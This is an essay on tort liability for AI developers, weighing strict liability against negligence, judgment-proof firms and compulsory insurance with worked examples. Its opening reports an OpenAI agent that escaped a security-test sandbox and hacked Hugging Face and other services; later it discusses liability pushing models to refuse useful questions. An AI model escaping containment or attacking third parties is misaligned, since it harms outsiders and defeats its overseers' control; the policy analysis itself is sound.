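# Making AI Developers Bear the Cost of the Risks They Create Through Tort Liability

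## Why liability is meant to make AI developers pay for risk to others

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people demand payment from whoever is responsible for their injury, even without a contract. In the United States, most of it is state law that judges have developed case by case. It determines when an AI developer must pay the people its model harms. These payments compensate victims, but the prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, which economists who study law care about at least as much as compensation.

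In July 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped the confined environment in which OpenAI was running a security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts open-source models and datasets. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported the company's admission on July 22. Eight days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had also accessed four other public services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). By September, *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) put the number of agents at 1,200 or more and reported that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI has reimbursed any of that work. If it hasn't, a third party has paid part of the cost of OpenAI's test.

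Senators discussed the incident at a hearing on September 30. Several from both parties argued that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Republican Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, spoke of agents that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. If a company made the product recklessly, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release that Targeted News Service carried.

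How much such a bill would change depends on the fault it requires, and reports differ on what that is. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because the defendant must have known about a serious risk and disregarded it. Roll Call described Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a test for developers that is easier to prove and uses the language of negligence. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or "should have known", that its agent was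 capable of hacking. Reports from early October also differ on whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later only of plans to do so.

Neither version amounts to strict liability, which the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged the senators to adopt. According to LaCasse, Ohm wanted it only for serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. He also proposed letting private parties sue developers and deployers for their losses under the anti-hacking law, which comes closer to covering that case.

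In the House, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims over them. The economic case for the bill, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, is that otherwise "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions".

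Other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. But some opponents of new regulation also support liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

### The argument and its premises

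All of these people rely on an argument that economics textbooks usually illustrate with pollution. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out or trade with them. The rebuilding at Hugging Face was a negative externality. A company internalizes a cost when it bears the cost itself and therefore considers it when making decisions. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) calls the externality the core policy problem of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Companies that train and deploy these systems create risks they do not bear, including the risk that a model helps terrorists build a bioweapon.

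The argument has four premises:

1. Developing and deploying advanced AI puts third parties at risk.
2. Developers ignore costs that they do not bear.
3. Damages equal to the harm put those costs into developers' decisions.
4. Developers then take a risk only when its benefits exceed its full cost.

The events of July 2026 are enough to establish the first premise, at least for harms of moderate size. Customers can refuse a dangerous product or bargain over the contract, but Hugging Face could do neither.

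The second premise is too strong. Companies care about their reputations, and Cross reported that OpenAI slowed its research after the intrusions, apparently without a court order. The argument still holds if developers give harm to strangers less weight than harm to themselves. Weil makes only this weaker claim when he writes that AI labs lack sufficiently strong incentives.

The third premise relies on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage is an expected harm of $10 million. If a safeguard costs $2 million and halves that probability, it removes $5 million of expected harm and is worth having. A developer that will never pay damages would still skip it, because the safeguard would cost $2 million and save the developer nothing. Compensatory damages equal the harm the plaintiff suffered, so if the developer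 had to pay them for all the harm, it would buy the safeguard to save $5 million in expected damages.

The expectation of having to pay for harm motivates the developer in this example. The payment itself comes too late to prevent the harm, and a developer that buys the safeguard may never have to pay. Weil makes this point and concludes that legislatures should settle the liability rules early, because courts may take too long to make them clear.

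Vague law therefore weakens the incentive even if it would compensate some victims in the end. Say the developer in the example thinks it would end up paying for only a quarter of the harm, because some victims will not sue and others will lose. The safeguard now saves it $1.25 million in expected damages and costs $2 million, so it goes without. Something like this may describe the present position. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by rogue agents, or how careful developers have to be, and that a model's behavior depends on its user as well as its developer. Bessent and Sacks may be right to prefer liability to new rules, but existing law will deter little until developers can tell what it demands of them. (The premise also assumes that the developer has the money to pay, which for the largest harms it does not.)

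### Liability compared with a tax

Liability is only one way to internalize a cost. The standard alternative is a tax equal to the expected harm, which the company pays in advance whether or not anything goes wrong. Many economists favor this for greenhouse gases, which raises the question of why AI should be treated differently.

Weil favors liability over a tax for AI because a court can assess harm after it happens, while a tax authority would have to estimate the risk in advance. Authorities can estimate fairly well how much an extra ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, which is all a tax requires, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody can say with much confidence how much risk a given training run or release adds, so a tax authority would not know what to charge. However, the harms are likely to be more concentrated, and investigators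 can often trace them to a particular system and the people behind it.

The July intrusions illustrate this quite well. It is hard to imagine an official in early 2026 setting the right tax on a single OpenAI security test. By the end of July, however, the public knew whose agent was involved and who some of the victims were.

But they knew because OpenAI told them, which exposes a weakness in the comparison. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. If he is right, liability will make harms somewhat harder to trace, and traceability was the reason for choosing it over a tax. Rules requiring companies to report incidents would help.

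Some harms also escape liability no matter how open everyone is. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model whose design helps Chinese laboratories catch up. That puts pressure on OpenAI to hurry, and OpenAI releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta liable for contributing to that harm, because the chain of causes is too long and runs through other people's choices. Weil concludes that open release may need direct regulation. He makes a similar concession about political disinformation, for which tort law offers no remedy. Damages therefore make developers bear only the external costs that courts recognize and can attribute to someone.

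### Benefits that developers do not capture

Critics have most reason to attack the fourth premise. Weil writes that strict liability, if courts apply it properly, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. Whether this is true depends on whose benefits one counts, because a developer counts only those it can charge for.

Suppose a project would earn its developer $50 million after expenses, cause $80 million in expected harm to others, and give outsiders $40 million in benefits for which the developer receives nothing. Society as a whole would gain $10 million ($50 million plus $40 million minus $80 million), so the project should go ahead. Under full strict liability, however, the developer would abandon it because the $80 million in expected damages exceeds its own $50 million gain. A subsidy of $40 million, equal to the outside benefit, would make the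 project worth pursuing.

| Rule | Developer's expected gain | Outcome | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50m | Goes ahead | $10m |
| Full strict liability | −$30m | Stops | $0 |
| Full strict liability and a $40m subsidy | $10m | Goes ahead | $10m |

(Damages and subsidies move money from one group to another, so they cancel out of the last column.)

Having no liability works as well as the subsidy here, but only by luck. If the outside benefit were $10 million, the project would cost society $20 million on balance. A developer free of liability would still go ahead, while one that paid damages and received a $10 million subsidy would not. With outside benefits of $40 million, strict liability without a subsidy blocks a worthwhile project only when expected harm is between $50 million and $90 million. Below that range the developer proceeds anyway, and above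 it the project should not go ahead.

A developer may also have options besides going ahead or giving up. Suppose it could spend $5 million on safeguards that cut the expected harm from $80 million to $40 million. Under strict liability, it would do so and keep $5 million, while society gained $45 million. Without liability, it would save the $5 million, and society would gain the original $10 million. Weil relies on cases like this one to argue that if developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, liability mostly pushes them to do that.

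Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale and is Weil's most detailed critic, thinks the outside benefits of AI are too large and too varied for this to settle the matter. He writes about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots and agents. Much of what they produce is useful to people who never pay the developer. A programmer who asks a model how a security flaw works may then repair software that thousands of strangers use. Another user may ask the same question to break in. A developer strictly liable for the misuse pays for the break-in but earns almost nothing from the repair, so its safest course is to have the model refuse the question. On this view, most of the harm from strict liability comes from useful answers that models withhold, a loss hardly anyone would notice. This is one of his main reasons for preferring negligence, under which a court can consider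 benefits to outsiders when deciding whether the developer behaved reasonably.

Steven Shavell, a leading economist of tort law, and Weil both reply that the law should keep strict liability for the harms and subsidize the benefits. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on grants, tax credits and other support. He argues that excusing developers from paying for part of the harm they cause is also a subsidy, and a poorly targeted one. The example supports his point, since relief from liability is worth $80 million to the developer whether outsiders gain $40 million or nothing, and would be worth more if the project were more dangerous.

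Ramakrishnan replies that no government could target its subsidies finely enough. Suppose one category of answers earns a developer $1 million a year, causes $3 million of expected harm through misuse and brings outsiders $5 million of benefits. Answering is worth $3 million to society, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 million, so it refuses to answer. A $50 million research grant would not change this, since the developer could take the grant and still refuse. The subsidy has to reward those particular answers. It must also exclude a similar category with the same fees and harm but only $1 million of benefits to outsiders, where the developer should refuse. An agency would need figures like these for an enormous number of uses, and would have to revise them with each new model.

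This seems right for the subsidies that exist now. Grants and prizes can pay for a line of research, but they don't influence a model's policy on what to answer. It is less clear that negligence does better, because a judge or jury that weighs benefits to others needs much the same figures. Courts have an advantage in that they need the figures only for cases that come to trial. But developers set their refusal policies long before any trial, and if they cannot predict how a court will value those benefits, they may refuse doubtful questions under negligence too.

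## Strict liability, negligence and the amount of risky activity

Benefits to outsiders are a reason to prefer negligence, but the main economic argument for strict liability concerns how much of a risky activity people carry out. Even a careful driver may hit a pedestrian, and driving more makes this more likely. Economists therefore distinguish a person's care level (how much precaution they take each time) from their activity level (how much they do the activity, if at all).

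Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that either rule can induce people to take proper care, but only strict liability also makes them limit how much they engage in a risky activity. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing to a pedestrian he injures, so he can ignore that danger when deciding whether to drive, and he drives too much. Under strict liability, he pays for every injury, so he drives only if the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay. For businesses, the effect works through prices. If careful taxi firms owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, their fares will not cover the cost of those accidents, and people will take too many taxis.

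### An example with four deployments

Suppose a developer could deploy a model in four markets, one after another. The deployments are worth $40 million, $25 million, $15 million and $8 million to the developer before safety spending. Each causes $30 million in expected harm to strangers if the developer takes no care. Care costs $5 million per deployment and cuts the expected harm to $12 million.

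Care is worth taking because it prevents $18 million of harm for $5 million. A careful deployment then costs society $17 million in total, so only the first two deployments are worthwhile.

| Rule | Deployments | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2, careful | $24m | $31m | $31m |
| Negligence | 4, careful | $48m | $68m | $20m |
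| No liability | 4, careless | $120m | $88m | −$32m |

Under strict liability, the developer pays the full $17 million for each deployment and stops after two, because the third is worth only $15 million. Under negligence, it spends $5 million on care for each deployment and owes nothing for the remaining harm, so even the $8 million deployment is profitable. With no liability, it pays for neither the care nor the harm.

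Most of the improvement in this example comes from care. Moving from no liability to negligence gains society $52 million, and moving from negligence to strict liability gains another $11 million. If care were less effective, and the same $5 million cut the expected harm only to $22 million, strict liability would lead to one deployment and a social gain of $13 million, while negligence would still lead to all four deployments and a social loss of $20 million. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully.

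Courts applying negligence could recover some of the loss by demanding too much care. Suppose that in the original example they required $9 million of precautions, which cut the harm to $10 million. The extra $4 million would be wasteful in itself, since it prevents only $2 million of harm. But the $8 million deployment would no longer be profitable, and society would gain $23 million instead of $20 million. Shavell found that, for this reason, the best negligence standard is usually stricter than the ideal level of care.

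This assumes that courts decide cases accurately, lawsuits cost nothing, developers can pay damages, developers capture the benefits of what they do, and victims cannot protect themselves.

The case for strict liability mostly gets stronger if we stop assuming that courts are accurate. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because it knows that a victim would struggle to prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm compares the price of a new crane with the accidents the new crane would prevent. The court only has to establish how much harm occurred and who caused it, so it doesn't need to know anything about cranes.

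Shavell proved that when victims can also reduce the risk, no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability usually comes with a defense that frees the injurer from liability if the victim was careless. Victims then take care, but they have no reason to limit their activity, since they expect compensation. Under negligence, victims do limit their activity, because they bear the losses that careful injurers cause. Strict liability is better when controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's.

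This argument still favors strict liability for many of the harms people fear from AI. People infected by an engineered virus, for example, were only going about their lives. The case is less clear when the victim is a company that chose how much sensitive data to keep online, where hackers using AI might steal it. It is also weaker when the victims are the developer's own customers. If they know the risk, they consider it along with the price and buy the right amount even under negligence. If they underestimate the risk, they buy too much.

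### Whether negligence covers the decision to build

In *The case for AI liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025) applies this argument to the decision to build an AI system at all. He points out that when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system that nobody knew how to make safe.

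Weil makes the point more strongly in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil argues that some failures come from emergent model behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent, and that developers are not negligent in these cases because there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have decided not to release the model. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can be described as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second more natural. He also argues that courts already treat such decisions as possible negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company violates its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English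 case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket there created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

Courts sometimes refuse to hear claims that an activity is negligent in itself. Ramakrishnan thinks they do so for driving because social norms accept its risks, and that no such norm protects the release of a dangerous AI system. Courts instruct jurors only to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer that told jurors it could not have prevented its model's behavior would risk punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation that are meant to punish or deter. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defense. OpenAI, which faces a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, responded instead that it had tested the model thoroughly.

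He is right that negligence can cover a decision to release, but the two cases give his argument only limited support. The cricket club won because the risk was small. A drug too harmful for anyone is an extreme case, while nearly every AI model is useful to somebody. The defenses developers have chosen so far are also weak evidence, since a company that can point to its testing has no need to argue that testing was useless.

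Shavell had already explained that courts usually leave activity levels alone because judging them would mean deciding how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. He expected exceptions where the right level is easy to see. On that view, a court might well condemn the release of a model with a large known chance of causing mass deaths, but would be unlikely to condemn the third deployment in the example, which is worth $15 million and costs society $17 million. So Ramakrishnan's reply works for flagrant cases, but Weil's criticism holds for closer ones. How much that criticism matters depends on how many releases are close calls, and there are no good figures on that.

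### Precautions that nobody has discovered

Weil also applies the argument to research. Negligence requires developers to adopt well-established safety practices, so Weil argues that only strict liability gives them a reason to look for new ones. Shavell argued in 1980 that the same is true of safety research in general if courts leave research out of the standard of care.

Suppose the developer with four possible deployments could spend $6 million on research that would cut the remaining harm of each careful deployment from $12 million to $6 million. Under negligence, the developer already owes nothing for that harm, so the research would save it nothing. Society would gain $18 million after the cost of the research, because each of the four deployments would do $6 million less harm. Under strict liability, the research would save the developer $12 million on its first two deployments and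 make the third worth carrying out, for another $4 million. The developer would come out $10 million ahead after paying for the research, so it would fund it.

 

The example leaves out that rivals can often copy a safety discovery without paying for it. Weil recognizes that this leaves companies with too little reason to do safety research even under strict liability, and suggests supplementing liability with prizes, subsidies and direct government investment.

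### Proving fault and causation

Strict liability also spares the plaintiff from proving fault. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, calls that proof "an impossible burden" because only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

Proving that an AI developer was negligent can be hard, but it is possible. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can judge whether a company behaved reasonably without knowing how its model reached a decision. Plaintiffs can also obtain internal records through a lawsuit, though this is slow and expensive. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence law but make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer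 negligence from the malfunction alone. A bolder version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either version would help plaintiffs much less when a model works as designed and a criminal misuses it.

Causation is an obstacle under both rules, because the plaintiff must show that the developer's model caused the harm. Negligence also requires the plaintiff to show that the developer's carelessness caused it. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because models are so opaque.

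Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

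Judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of fault is strong. For example, if a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, and it is unclear what difference the chatbot made, evidence that the developer ignored warnings might persuade a judge to let the jury decide. Ramakrishnan suggests that if fault no longer mattered, judges might dismiss more of these cases for lack of causation. He admits that this is speculative, but it means that removing the need to prove fault may help plaintiffs less than it appears to.

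### Incentives to look for risks

A developer that tests its model for dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use. The results may help them prove causation, and may show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to test, but regulators can often compel them to test or disclose, while AI developers face less regulatory pressure to do either.

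Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability may make this worse. A good record of testing helps a developer show that it was careful, which is a defense under negligence but not under strict liability. Evidence that the model causes harm is more damaging under strict liability, because the plaintiff has to prove little else.

Suppose a $1 million test would reveal a flaw, and fixing it would cut expected harm from $10 million to $6 million. The test would also create records that let victims trace all the harm to the model, instead of only half. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $5 million if it doesn't test and $7 million if it does, including the cost of the test. It therefore skips the test, although testing would have produced a net gain to society of $3 million. Under negligence, it would run the test if courts would find it negligent for releasing the model untested but not for releasing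 it tested and repaired. Testing would then cost it $1 million and save it $5 million in expected liability.

If victims could trace 90 percent of the harm without the records, the strictly liable developer would expect to pay $9 million after skipping the test, so it would run the test. If courts did not consider it negligent to skip the test, the developer in the original example would skip it under either rule. Ramakrishnan's worry is therefore most serious when the harm is hard to trace and courts already expect the test.

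His own example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it may be possible to trace a cyberattack to the model through the server logs. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Developers therefore have an incentive under either rule to choose the riskier kind of release, but under negligence a court might treat that choice as a failure to take care.

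Negligence suits also expose misconduct, because plaintiffs have to look for it. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Strict liability would weaken the incentive to look for such facts but not eliminate it, since plaintiffs would still want them to claim punitive damages.

### The law as it stands

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, but it has large gaps. If a carelessly designed AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may not be liable, because negligence law seldom imposes a duty to protect others from purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

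Plaintiffs are now testing these limits in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from one week in October. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company from the suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

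Product liability is another possibility, but courts have not settled whether AI models are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one, but the parties later settled, so the ruling is a weak precedent. Even if the law were settled, plaintiffs would often have to prove something close to negligence. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains, those who complain of a bad design or a missing warning usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Product liability also covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would probably not have covered the OpenAI agent that escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face.

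That leaves the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, under which US courts apply strict liability to blasting, for example. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that it suits AI because even the creators do not know what their technology can do. Many courts follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The third Restatement sets two conditions:

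1. Even with reasonable care on all sides, the activity still carries a serious, foreseeable danger of physical harm.
2. The activity is not in common usage.

The second Restatement instead lists six factors for courts to weigh, of which common usage is one.

Weil thinks the second condition, that the activity be uncommon, is easy to meet because training and deploying frontier models takes enormous computing resources. He thinks the main dispute is whether the risk is high enough. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make the activity harder to call uncommon. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

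Weil's view of common usage may be too optimistic even now. An activity can count as common even if only one company carries it out, as long as it is pervasive in the community. Shavell gives gas pipelines and power lines as examples. Courts have also found fireworks displays, petroleum storage and the transport of hazardous substances to be common. Few companies train frontier models, but a court could easily decide that deploying them is pervasive.

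Shavell thinks courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. If an activity is dangerous enough to justify strict liability when one person does it, it is no less dangerous when thousands do, and it causes more accidents. He found no other country with this requirement. He traces it to the first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, whose advisers seem to have invented it rather than taken it from earlier cases.

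Legislatures can avoid the problem by imposing strict liability themselves. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make a developer liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer had missed.

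The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not require the AI model's conduct to resemble a tort, but it applies only to catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage caused by a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller harms would remain under existing law, which only weakly limits how much developers deploy. The bill covers the harms that developers are least likely to be able to pay for.

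## Harms larger than a developer can pay

The catastrophes in that bill are a problem for any liability rule, because a developer cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call people and companies judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens their incentive to avoid harm. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability just like a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

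### A developer with $5 billion to lose

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The probability of that damage is 2 percent if the developer takes no precautions. The developer can cut the probability to 1 percent for $10 million, to 0.5 percent for $50 million or to 0.1 percent for $200 million. The totals below follow from his figures but are not his own. Each adds the cost of precautions to the damages the developer can expect to pay under strict liability.

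| Safety spending | Risk of catastrophe | Total cost if the developer can pay everything | Total cost if it has $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

A developer that could pay for all the harm would spend $200 million on reducing the risk. The developer with $5 billion spends $10 million, which leaves the risk ten times as high. This saves the developer $145 million but costs society as a whole $1.61 billion.

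The developer would choose the $50 million option if it had assets between $8 billion and $37.5 billion, and the $200 million option if it had more. It would therefore not need the full $200 billion in assets to behave well.

### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer better incentives than strict liability when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. More care makes a catastrophe less likely under either rule, but under negligence, enough care also removes the liability, so the developer keeps its assets even if the catastrophe happens. A company's lawyers can then tell its management that good safety practice protects the firm from bankruptcy, an argument they could not make under strict liability. Shavell's model partly supports him, because in it companies start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence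 than under strict liability.

On Ramakrishnan's figures, the result depends on what courts require. If they consider the $50 million option sufficient, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, or spend $10 million and face a total expected cost of $60 million. It spends the $50 million, which halves the risk. But if courts require the $200 million option, which is best for society, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid the same $60 million cost. It therefore spends only $10 million, as it would under strict liability.

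So negligence improves this developer's care only if courts require less than the ideal level, and it never gets the developer to take that level. A lenient standard could also lead richer developers to take less care. A developer with $40 billion would choose the $200 million option under strict liability, but could stop at $50 million if the law required no more. If courts required the ideal level, negligence would do better than strict liability only for developers with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion.

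All this assumes that developers know what a court will decide. If the $5 billion developer is sure to lose in court after spending $10 million, it will spend $50 million only if it thinks this gives it more than a 60 percent chance of winning. Those are high odds to expect from a jury that has just heard about $200 billion of damage. Ramakrishnan writes that even a modest improvement in the odds would be a significant incentive, but he is considering a developer that could lose almost $1 trillion. With a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth nearly $1 billion to that developer and only $5 million to the one with $5 billion.

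MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reached the opposite conclusion about the two rules. In Shavell's model care takes effort rather than money, and MacMinn found that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it. Victims can't collect money already spent on safety, so safety is slightly cheaper for a company that expects to lose everything. In Ramakrishnan's example, this effect changes the totals by less than $1 million, so it does not affect the choice.

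### What developers could pay

How many developers are in this position depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could survive a liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash but might have raised it, if the disaster had not scared off their investors. These figures date from mid-2025 and the startups' finances change quickly. (Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, and it has since filed to go public.)

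Trout concludes that AI developers' inability to pay for very large harms is a smaller problem than their overconfidence and the race for market share. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

He may be right about the two men, but he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most commercial insurers will cover for one company, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A loss the size of Katrina's would hurt even Alphabet, and no company could pay for a pandemic. A high stock market value would not help victims much, because it would collapse along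 with the company's prospects. A startup's most valuable assets are often its algorithms and its staff, and the staff can leave.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could increase what victims can collect, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the developer in Ramakrishnan's example stayed with the $10 million option, full coverage would cost at least $2 billion, while its own expected loss is only $50 million. The rest of the premium would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. For this reason, some proposals would make insurance compulsory.

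Shavell found that the effect of insurance on care depends on whether insurers can observe how much care the developer takes. If they can, choosing the $200 million safety option over the $10 million one cuts the premium for full cover from $2 billion to $200 million, so the developer chooses it. If they cannot, the premium is the same whatever the developer does, so it spends nothing on safety. Insurers expect this and charge $4 billion. The risk is then 2 percent, twice what it would be without insurance. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the harm.

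Even then, compulsory insurance would improve the decision whether to go ahead with a project, because a developer that must pay $4 billion in advance will do so only if the project is worth more than that. Insurance can therefore correct the activity level while making care worse. It can also stop projects that should go ahead. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that some people cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it causes, for instance because the gains arrive only later. The best requirement may therefore be less than full cover.

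Cyber insurance gives some idea of how well insurers can observe the care a company takes. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied it in a 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. According to Trout, they expect insurers to have great difficulty telling safer AI companies from more dangerous ones, and to base premiums on crude facts such as a company's size and the sector that uses its products. Trout replies that insurers can also refuse to cover companies that skip particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. This works for precautions that an insurer can name and check, but it helps much less when a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

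Insurers also have few past losses from which to calculate a premium. Trout looked at how insurers had priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks. He found that they price the dangers they have thought of fairly well, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but do very badly with those they have overlooked, such as the September 11 attacks or the lengthy Covid lockdowns.

### What insurers cover in 2026

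Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims (Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Others now exclude it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

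The worry about insurers excluding AI is mostly about businesses that use it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government to help create an insurance market that would speed up adoption. But exclusions can also help safety, because an insurer that excludes AI and then sells separate cover for it has to examine the risk. An insurer that covers AI without assessing the risk charges careful and careless customers the same, which is the worst case in Shavell's model.

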